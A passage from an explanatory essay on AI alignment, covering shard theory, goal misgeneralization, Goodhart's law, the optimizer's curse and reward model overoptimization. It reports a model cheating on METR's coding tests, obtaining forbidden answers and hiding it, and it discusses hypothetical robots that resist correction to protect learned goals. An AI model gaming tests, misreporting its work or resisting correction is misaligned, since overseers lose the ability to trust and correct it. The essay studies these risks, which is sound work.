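More recently, researchers have looked for knowledge that a model has learned to conceal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One of their tools, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into the words that the model would produce if it stopped there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept.

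Other researchers have moved from probes that answer one question to decoders that answer many. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites two examples, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. Its own method trains a second personality inside the model, which can draw directly on the model's inner states. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on Llama-3 and Mistral models, measuring both how often it finds hidden knowledge and how often it wrongly reports it. False alarms matter for a vault because an owner who gets them constantly will start to ignore them.

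A decoder that answers questions about another network's activations is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind, and it has the same problem if its training answers come only from cases that people understand. Cywiński and colleagues could confirm their success because they had chosen the secret word themselves, but the owner of the SmartVault doesn't already know whether the diamond is there, so she can't check the reporter's answer in this way.

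## What trained systems learn to pursue

The engineer could reward the robot for approaching diamonds and hope that it comes to want them, instead of writing a test for diamonds or trying to extract one from a network. Most machine learning works more like this. Engineers adjust a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to each input, until its behavior scores well. What the network then pursues is partly an empirical question, although the best-known optimistic answer is a story about a hypothetical robot.

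### Training a robot near real diamonds

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes how ordinary training methods might produce an AI that makes a great many real diamonds. He isn't trying to get one that makes as many as possible, which he considers an unnatural goal for a mind and extremely hard to instill. He isn't trying to make it safe either, and in his story the AI kills everyone. Training has three stages:

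1. **Pretraining.** The network learns to predict a huge collection of data of several kinds, with more about diamonds than usual. It forms concepts of many things, including diamonds.
2. **Imitation.** The network learns to control a robot body by copying what people do in simulations. Some of them walk toward diamonds because they want them.
3. **Reward.** The robot works through harder and harder tasks, such as walking to a diamond, winning at simulated chess and solving real mazes. Each task ends near a diamond, where the robot gets its reward.

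The third stage uses a policy-gradient method, which changes the weights after a batch of attempts so that rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations. Many changes would make the robot approach the diamond more often. Turner expects the easiest ones to use a concept the network already has, giving it a rule like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it". He calls this kind of learned influence a shard. A shard affects decisions only in some situations.

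The rule "go to gems" would earn the same rewards, so the trainers sometimes put other things in the diamond's place and penalize the robot for approaching them.

| In front of the robot | Reward for approaching | "Go to objects" | "Go to shiny things" | "Go to gems" | "Go to diamonds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Positive | Approaches | Approaches | Approaches | Approaches |
| Sapphire | Negative | Approaches | Approaches | Approaches | Stays away |
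| Shiny white object | Negative | Approaches | Approaches | Stays away | Stays away |
| Five chairs | Negative | Approaches | Stays away | Stays away | Stays away |

Only the last rule gets every case right. Turner wants to do this before the robot understands that people are training it. A more sophisticated robot that loved shiny things might avoid sapphires to stop the trainers from changing what it loves.

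"Diamond or moissanite" also fits every case in the table, which leaves the kind of ambiguity Fodor described. Turner relies on pretraining to resolve it. If the network already has a humanlike concept of diamond, the rewards only have to connect that concept to decisions, and nobody has to define how pure a diamond must be. He thinks a few mistaken rewards would do little harm. A systematic mistake seems worse. If the trainers take every moissanite for a diamond, then "what the trainers take for a diamond" fits the rewards better than "diamond" does, just as mislabeled cases favored the dishonest reporter in the SmartVault example.

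As the robot gets smarter, its world model changes, but every reward still comes with a diamond. Training therefore keeps strengthening decisions that use the diamond concept, so in Turner's story the robot never stops using the concept as its model grows. This removes the need to translate the goal into each new model, as De Blanc wanted to do. The trainers also reward the robot for preferring a 50% chance of five diamonds (2.5 on average) to two diamonds for certain, to make it more ambitious.

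Eventually the robot understands its own training. It then has a reason to protect its interest in diamonds, since caring less about them would lead to fewer diamonds. It might test each change on a copy of itself and go back to a saved version if the copy's goals drift. By then it also has shards for winning games, gaining power and looking at diamonds, and its shards can conflict. For example, if the robot stops to look at a nearby diamond, it may miss its chance to collect 100 others, when it could have collected those first and looked afterward. Turner expects a kind of bargain among the shards to resolve such conflicts, leaving the robot with one consistent utility function that gives a lot of weight to diamonds.

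He lists several things that could go wrong. The diamond concept might not form, or the robot's decisions might not come to depend on it. A robot that wants to be near diamonds might also learn that its mind runs on a distant server farm, and it isn't obvious what "near" would mean to it then.

### Why reward might not become the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a far-sighted agent would work out that the reward signal is what matters and take control of it. Turner's story works only if this is wrong, at least for the robot he describes. He had given his reasons a few months earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thinks training will not usually produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

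Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to clean up by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in the can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that act, which were mostly about trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, the training algorithm would strengthen button-pressing, and the robot would end up pressing the button while trash piled up, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason not to press it.

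Textbooks contain proofs that certain learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps updating its estimate of the value of every possible state until the estimates settle. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, the agent would eventually travel there to take it. A real agent can't try everything, and one that tried to would soon destroy itself.

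A common counterargument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. This seems right, but it raises a problem for his own account, because diamonds also just accompanied reward. Selection alone gives no more reason to expect a robot that wants diamonds than one that wants reward.

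Turner later added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the system learns which acts to favor without planning through an explicit model. He accepts that AIXI maximizes reward. A commenter on his later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* adds that search methods also maximize reward, and that systems like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, combine such a search with learned habits. Cohen's argument was about agents that plan, so he and Turner are partly discussing different kinds of systems.

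Turner's essay also considers an agent trained on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Thoughts about mazes would help only in mazes, but thoughts about reward could help with every task and so be strengthened by all of them. Turner says he had not yet analyzed language models that go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Current commercial models fit both descriptions fairly well, so this case looks more important now than it did in 2022.

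### Outward goals from a crude sense

Animals offer some reason for optimism. The taste of sugar is a chemical signal on the tongue, about as proximal as a signal can be, yet animals learn from it to care about fruit and where it grows. *Shard Theory*, a 2024 review, recounts an example from Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope. Though the reward is always the taste of juice, a baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to picture where it might be.

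Taste is also much harder to fool than sight, because a film of a peach looks like a peach but nobody can eat it. So the engineer might do better to reward her robot for readings from a heat probe that has to touch the stone than for what its camera shows. But an animal uses up its food and has to find more, whereas a robot could press its probe against the same diamond forever. She would have to reward the robot only once per stone, or for adding to a pile, and so would need some way to recognize individual stones or measure piles.

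It is unclear how useful the comparison is. The review finds that shard theory resembles what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences, which may make people's values depend less on particular situations. Turner also concedes that an AI will not share the built-in tendencies of a human brain. Artificial sweeteners show that taste can be fooled, too.

### Soares's objections

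Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Turner within days in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He doubts that the training would produce a highly intelligent agent. A robot trained only around diamonds never has to think very hard. Once the trainers add tasks that require thought, the rewards will also strengthen goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

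Turner replied that his training already includes such tasks, each with a diamond at the end. He agreed that the robot will acquire other goals along the way. He also suggested that reinforcement learning might take the robot beyond the people it imitates by finding better ways to combine the skills it has copied, just as simple statistical formulas often beat human experts who know which facts matter but weigh them badly.

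Soares also expects the robot to acquire several goals similar to the intended one, about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than making sure diamonds exist. Turner asks why the robot would acquire these instead of a diamond goal rather than alongside one. But he agrees that the right shard may fail to form, and calls this one of the main ways he expects his story to go wrong. He thinks fairly simple changes to the training could fix the problem.

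The deeper disagreement is about what happens when the robot starts to reflect on its goals. People's values often apply only in some situations. Soares says that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who thought hard about this inconsistency might decide to care more about people she can't see, or less about the ones she can. She might also side with the weaker of two feelings. For example, a person may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel only a faint unease about it, and still decide that the unease is right. So even if a diamond shard is strong during training, Soares sees no reason to think that it will prevail. He expects the final mixture of goals to favor filling the universe with something that isn't diamond.

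Turner answers that a robot with a strong diamond shard would foresee this. If it considered adopting a utility function that leads to no diamonds, it would reject the plan for that reason. He distinguishes two kinds of conflict between shards. Enjoying cruelty directly opposes kindness, so one may eliminate the other. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples conflict only over materials, which the robot could divide between the two uses, assigning each comet to the use it suits best. Turner still takes the worry seriously.

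Under this answer, the robot protects whatever concept it has. If the shard tracks real diamonds, the robot will reject plans that lead to fewer of them. If it tracks sparkling stones, the robot will protect that interest just as carefully and resist an engineer who tries to correct it. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid that kept collecting rocks had the same fault. Whether the robot pursues real diamonds therefore depends almost entirely on the early stage at which the concept becomes attached to decisions.

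A reader of Turner's essay questioned its assumption that what a network learns first shapes what it learns later. In very large networks, the reader argued, each update is small, and the network may behave more as if it held many hypotheses at once and strengthened every one that fits. A shard that formed early would then have less of an advantage. Another commenter, replying to Soares, thought that reflection would favor the shards most involved in reflecting, such as an interest in science or in power, and would treat the rest as urges to work around, like a craving for ice cream.

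Soares's last complaint is that Turner changed the problem. The point of the diamond maximizer was to learn how to aim a mind at a chosen target reliably, and nobody would learn that from a method that yields some diamonds by luck. Turner says he never claimed to solve the original problem and thinks it was the wrong one to choose. He compares his proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which was good advice even though nobody could say what the trained networks would look like inside.

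### The agent that ignored the coin

Experiments with small networks had already shown that a correct reward isn't enough to produce the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

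They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for a different goal. To make "appears" precise, they treat the goal as a hypothesis about the agent's path $\tau$. If $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of a goal $R$, then

$$\eta(R\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

They also require that the path be more probable if the agent has some goal than if it just follows a fixed program. Suppose an observer starts with equal probabilities for "get the coin" and "reach the right end". He learns nothing from the training levels, because the agent would behave the same way under either goal. Then he sees the agent pass a coin within easy reach. If passing the coin had a probability of 0.05 under the first goal and 0.90 under the second, the second goal now has a probability of about 0.95.

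The exact goal is still hard to infer from this behavior, because "run toward a tall wall" would also have explained it. The researchers needed further experiments to favor "run right". They also found that the part of the trained system that chose the moves favored a direction, while the part that estimated future reward favored a location, so a system like this may not have a single goal.

In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards were consistent with pursuing either the color or the shape, so this counts as an error only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue the line. In a third experiment, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. After training where keys were scarce, it was tested where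 they were plentiful, and it usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

Success rates can be misleading because an agent can reach the coin without pursuing it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on possible remedies, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. The baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent running right will bump into many coins by accident. The remaining difference could come from being better at avoiding lava. In one level the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. An agent that learned by the paper's own method went back for the coin in the same situation and succeeded in 65.42% of levels.

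The same game provides good evidence that training can work as intended. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere. But the maze agents, which had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner, kept using the corner as a guide until the region that held the cheese was quite large. The engineer would also have to know which feature to vary, which in the coin game requires noticing that the coin never moves.

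Another remedy is to let the agent ask for help. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that asking for help consistently improved a CoinRun agent's results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after making a mistake. Its internal state seemed not to represent the coin at all, so a detector for unusual inputs, which worked well on the quirky language models, had nothing to detect here.

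CoinRun is limited evidence against Turner, because its agents learned from the game alone. They had no concept of a coin for reward to attach to, and he expects pretraining to supply one. The results support his view that reward itself needn't become the goal, since an agent pursuing points would have gone back for the coin. They also support Soares, because the agents learned to pursue a correlate that nobody intended.

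### Passing the test without doing the task

Current language models are much closer to Turner's starting point. They have concepts of almost everything people write about. They usually understand what a programming task asks for, but some still satisfy the test instead of doing the task.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026), to try to measure how long a task it could complete. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

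METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol exploited flaws in the test setup, obtained answers it wasn't supposed to see and then tried to hide what it had done. Sol's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. Suppose a model honestly completes 45 of 100 attempts at 12-hour tasks and cheats its way through another 20. Under METR's normal rule, cheating counts as failure, so the model succeeds 45% of the time and its horizon is below 12 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the rate to 65% and puts the horizon above 12 hours. For Sol, the normal rule gave 11.3 hours and the other gave more than 270. METR considers neither figure reliable, and the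 larger one is far beyond the longest task in the set.

OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers, which presumably made cheating easier to spot. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. They approved an unflattering result, but readers can't tell whether the review changed anything else. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card.

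Sol cheated on tasks set by an outside evaluator, which suggests that attention to the scorer can carry over from training to new tasks. This is what Turner's exception for varied training would lead us to expect, since developers train coding models on many different problems, and an automatic score is one of the few things those problems share. But "the tests pass" is a fact about a computer outside the model, just as "the trash is in the can" is a fact about a room, so a model could pursue passing tests without pursuing reward. Sol's behavior is compatible with Turner's claim as stated, but it undermines the hope that training will usually produce goals about the task rather than about how people check it.

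### What cheating reveals about a goal

A model may cheat because its goal is to pass tests or to look successful, or because it has a habit of taking shortcuts that earned reward. It may also have misunderstood what people would accept. If it hides the cheating, a misunderstanding is less likely, because it would have no reason to hide something it thought was acceptable. But hiding the cheating doesn't distinguish the other three explanations very well.

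An evaluator could try to distinguish between them by changing how the test relates to the task. The table shows the behavior expected under each of three simple goals.

| If the model wants | The tests also accept a fake | The tests reject the correct program | There are no tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working program | Writes the program | Writes the program anyway and reports the problem | Writes the program |
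| Passing tests | Uses the fake if it is easier | Writes something wrong that passes | Has nothing to aim for |
| The user's approval | Uses the fake if the user won't notice | Does whatever the user would prefer | Writes something convincing |

The middle column is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the model has to give up either the score or the task. A few such trials would reveal more than many ordinary ones, in which all three goals lead to the same program. But a model might recognize an artificial setup and behave differently, and a model acting out of habit can match any row of the table for a while.

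Under METR's strict rule, Sol's estimated horizon was still about 11 hours, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This means that it completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long, without any cheating that METR could detect. A theory that trained models care only about scorers has to account for this much intended behavior on difficult problems. METR's results fit two explanations. Doing the task may often be the easiest way to pass, or the model may want both to write working programs and to pass tests, much as Turner expected a robot to have several shards at once.

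The natural response is to penalize cheating in training, as Turner does with the sapphires. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of fakes, and each fake earns +1 if it gets through and −1 if they catch it. A fake earns $0.1\times 1-0.9\times 1=-0.8$ on average, so training will discourage it. But if the reviewers always miss one kind of fake, that kind earns +1 every time. Training may teach the model to stop cheating or to cheat only in that way. A commenter on Soares's post suggested training a million diamond robots with different rewards, studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, and using what the trainers learned to build the next batch, but worried that the robots that seemed better might just be better at lying.

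## How strong optimization enlarges small errors in a goal

Suppose training gives the robot a goal that is nearly right. The score it gives a plan mostly reflects how many diamonds the plan would bring up, but a few plans score too high. These errors rarely matter when the robot compares ten ordinary plans, but if it searches a billion plans for the highest score, it will probably find one that scores high because of an error. For instance, the glass-counting robot goes wrong only when there is plenty of glass within reach, which is more likely if it can reach more shafts.

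### The optimizer's curse

A similar problem affects agents whose goals are exactly right but who have to rely on estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, consider a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Her estimates are unbiased, so the errors for any given option average to zero. She should still expect the option she picks to be worth less than she estimated, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high.

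Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write $v$ for the true value of a shaft and $\hat v$ for its estimated value. Let $i$ be the shaft with the highest estimate and $j$ the shaft that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j$$

The first step holds because no shaft is truly worth more than $j$, and the second because no shaft has a higher estimate than $i$. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimate for $j$ is unbiased. So the disappointment on the left-hand side averages at least zero.

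The disappointment can be large. Suppose that all $n$ shafts are truly worth 0 and that each estimate has an independent error from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one estimate is at most $x$, the probability that all of them are is $\Phi(x)^n$. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest estimate, so its expected value is

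$$E_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of a single estimate. Chen and Tyler (1999) found that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/n})$ comes very close to this integral. The winner's expected estimate is about 0.85 among 3 shafts, 1.5 among 10, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. All of it is error, because every shaft is worthless.

The curse weakens when the options' true values are further apart. If three shafts are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and her expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, she picks the best one 98% of the time, and her expected disappointment is 0.07. (These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007). The original paper gave the disappointment in the first case as 0.22 because of a faulty simulation.) Errors that all the estimates share also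 do less harm. If a surveyor overrates every shaft on the hillside by the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

Because all the estimates in these examples are equally reliable, the decision maker still does as well as she can by choosing the option with the highest estimate, but she expects too much from it. Errors in a goal can do more damage than this, depending on how large they occasionally get.

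### Why extreme scores can carry almost no value

Let $V$ be the true value of a plan to the engineer, and let $X$ be the error in the robot's goal. The robot ranks plans by the proxy $U=V+X$. Suppose first that $V$ and $X$ are independent and both standard normal. Given a score of $u$, they have the same expected value, and since they add up to $u$, each expected value must be $u/2$. A plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. Searching harder for high-scoring plans therefore still increases the expected true value, but only by half as much as it increases the score.

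This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for any $x$ of 1 or more. Then one error in 100 is larger than 10, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. A plan that scores 20 might have a true value of 10 and an error of 10, or a true value of 0 and an error of 20. An error near 20 is only eight times rarer than an error near 10, but a true value near 10 is more than $10^{21}$ times rarer than one near 0. So the plan is almost certainly mediocre, with an error near 20.

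| Score of the plan | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With normally distributed error, scores of 10 or more would almost never occur. In the last column, the expected true value falls as the score rises, so a robot that stopped at a plan scoring 4 would serve the engineer better than one that kept looking until it found one scoring 100.

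Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite mean. The error must be "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed: when two such errors have a huge sum, it is nearly always because one of them is huge. Finally, large true values must be sufficiently rarer than large errors, so that for some $p>1$ the ratio $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. Then

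$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid U\ge t]=E[V]$$

In the limit, choosing among plans with extremely high scores is no better than choosing a plan at random. If the error instead has a very thin tail, as normally distributed error does, and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

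Their main concern is how developers train language models. Developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that de Blanc used to compare world models. Developers add it to keep the model giving the kinds of answers for which the predicted ratings are reliable.

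Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. Suppose the base model produces an answer that scores above a million once in two trillion tries. A new model that produces such answers once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise behaves the same, scores at least 10 points higher on average but diverges from the base model by only about 0.0002 bits. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so if the million-point answers score that high only because of error, people are no better off.

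The theorem shows that such models exist but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light-tailed rewards. They searched for strings of text with extreme rewards on the larger model and found nothing dramatic. A language model that used the best string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03 while greatly increasing its divergence. These results are somewhat reassuring about small reward models of that period, though errors in real life are often heavy-tailed.

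Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. In another of their examples, scores are exact except for plans with true values between −1 and 1, whose scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre plans, so the expected true value levels off at 1 or below as the score rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming that the error is independent of the true value.

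El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The plans in the table illustrate the weak form, since at worst the robot ends up with an average plan. It would end up below average only if it found plans that both score high and do real damage.

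### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the original law in 1975, writing about monetary policy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus noise, so the option with the best proxy score usually isn't the best option. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Likewise, if the robot picks digging sites by how many diamonds turned up in one bucket of soil, the bucket from the site it picks will tend to have held more diamonds than is typical for that site.

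In extremal Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. A robot's designer might have looked only at the stones in an old jewelry box, which are mostly glass, quartz and diamond. Among those stones, more sparkle is a good sign of diamond. But moissanite sparkles more than diamond, so a robot that looks for the most sparkling stone it can find or make will end up with moissanite. This is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range.

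Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. For example, rich diamond mines employ many guards, so a robot could use the number of guards as a proxy for the number of diamonds. If it then hired a thousand guards for an empty mine, it would raise the proxy without adding any diamonds.

In adversarial Goodhart, a reasonable proxy becomes unreliable once other agents have an incentive to exploit it. For example, if the owner of a worthless field learns that the robot judges sites by one bucket of soil, he can scatter a few cheap diamonds where it will dig.

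A robot can face several of these problems at once, and they need different remedies. Sampling more buckets of soil would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't help against an owner who can scatter more diamonds. Measuring sparkle, however many times, won't reveal that moissanite isn't diamond.

### Goals that leave something out

A goal can also be incomplete even if none of its scores are false. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose goal includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. Its main example is a system that ranks online content. The person's utility is the sum of four attributes, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at 100 or less.

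The same arithmetic applies to a mine. Suppose the engineer cares about diamonds, speed, the miners' safety and clean water in the river, but tells the robot only about diamonds and speed. No attribute can fall below 0. The mine starts out slow and safe.

| Stage | Diamonds | Speed | Safety | Clean water | Robot's score | Engineer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
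| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the engineer gains, because she has much more safety than diamonds and is glad to trade some of it for them. If she judged the robot by its early results, she would be delighted. But the robot keeps trading safety for diamonds after this stops being worthwhile, and she ends up worse off than if she had never switched it on.

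In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute such as safety were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to dig, so its optimization would not have settled.

The harm depends on how low the missing attributes can go. If a missing attribute can fall far enough, the second theorem gives an exact condition under which the robot is guaranteed to eventually push the engineer's utility below any given level, whatever incomplete list of attributes she chooses. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the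 result is either impossible or undesirable. One way to meet the condition, given some technical assumptions, is for each attribute to matter less and less, relative to the resources it takes, as the robot produces more of it.

The model also assumes that giving up some of any attribute always frees resources for the others. This doesn't always hold in a real mine. Timber props protect the miners, but they also keep the shaft open, so a robot that removed them would soon stop finding diamonds. The props protect the miners only until the robot discovers a way to dig without an open shaft.

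Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But the robot would need to know what those attributes are, and the engineer's list is incomplete. The second is for the engineer to revise the goal as the work proceeds. In the worst case this fails too, because the robot might ruin the river for a negligible gain in speed before she can react, and her only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot never wastes resources in this way, she can name the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use, let the robot run briefly, and then choose again. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she revises its goal, and doesn't interfere with her revisions. The two remedies can be combined, so that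 each round trades the attribute she currently values most against the one she values least and holds the rest fixed. This leads to the best possible state.

Adding something to a goal can be as harmful as omitting something. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly rewarding a means as if it were an end can cause severe misalignment. In one version of its example, the proxy reward is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of the final reward for being at an intermediate step. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for delivering a diamond and then needs 1,000 steps to prepare for the next delivery. Its designer also gives it 5 points for every step on which it holds a charged drill. Deliveries average about 0.1 points per step and holding the drill gives 5, so a robot that maximizes its average score stands still and holds the drill forever.

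### Overoptimized reward models

Some years earlier, experiments with language models had shown a rise and fall like that of the mine. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate it. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the result against the gold score. According to Kwa and colleagues' summary, performance on the true objective begins to fall if training moves the language model too far from its base model, even though training still improves the proxy score.

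Gao and colleagues discuss how causal Goodhart could arise here. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a proxy may learn to reward length. Optimizing against that proxy then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, because the models in their study were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models were. Coding models that exploit flaws in a test and hide that they did so are now much closer to that point, so we can't confidently extrapolate the 2022 curves to them.

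The theory of tails doesn't easily explain the decline in the gold score. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed rewards in the open reward models they tested, and if errors are light-tailed and independent, more optimization should keep increasing the true value. They suspect that the errors aren't independent, and that whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. They also allow that the 2022 reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models. The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would remove heavy tails, but not errors that go along with bad answers. It can also distort a goal whose true values vary enormously. For example, a prospector whose reward had a ceiling would have no reason to prefer a once-in-a-century find to a good week.

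### Correcting estimates toward the prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with what one believed beforehand. Suppose that before any survey, the engineer's beliefs about a shaft follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the survey has a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Her corrected estimate is

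$$E[v\mid\hat v]=m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v-m)$$

Suppose she expects a typical shaft to hold 3 diamonds, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful survey with an error of 1 puts shaft A at 5 diamonds, and a hasty survey with an error of 3 puts shaft B at 8. The corrected estimates are $3+0.5\times 2=4$ for A and $3+0.1\times 5=3.5$ for B, so she should dig shaft A. Smith and Winkler show that if she always chooses by corrected estimates, and her prior beliefs and the survey errors she assumes are correct, she will not be disappointed on average.

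Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities are supposed to come from. When there are many similar options, the spread of their estimates can supply part of the answer, because it shows how much such options usually vary. A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of hierarchical model, and that a similar paper published a year later did too but drew almost no attention. Companies that test product changes on random groups of users face the same curse, because they launch the changes that look best. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) address the resulting overoptimism by shrinking the measured effects.

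An error in a goal is harder to correct this way. A company can repeat a test to learn how noisy it is, but the engineer can't sample the errors in her robot's goal for plans nobody has thought of. If she assumes the wrong kind of error, the correction may not change the robot's choice. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, a robot that assumed normal errors would cut a score of 100 to 50 and a score of 4 to 2. It would still choose the plan with the higher score, whose expected true value is 0.03.

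### Quantilizers

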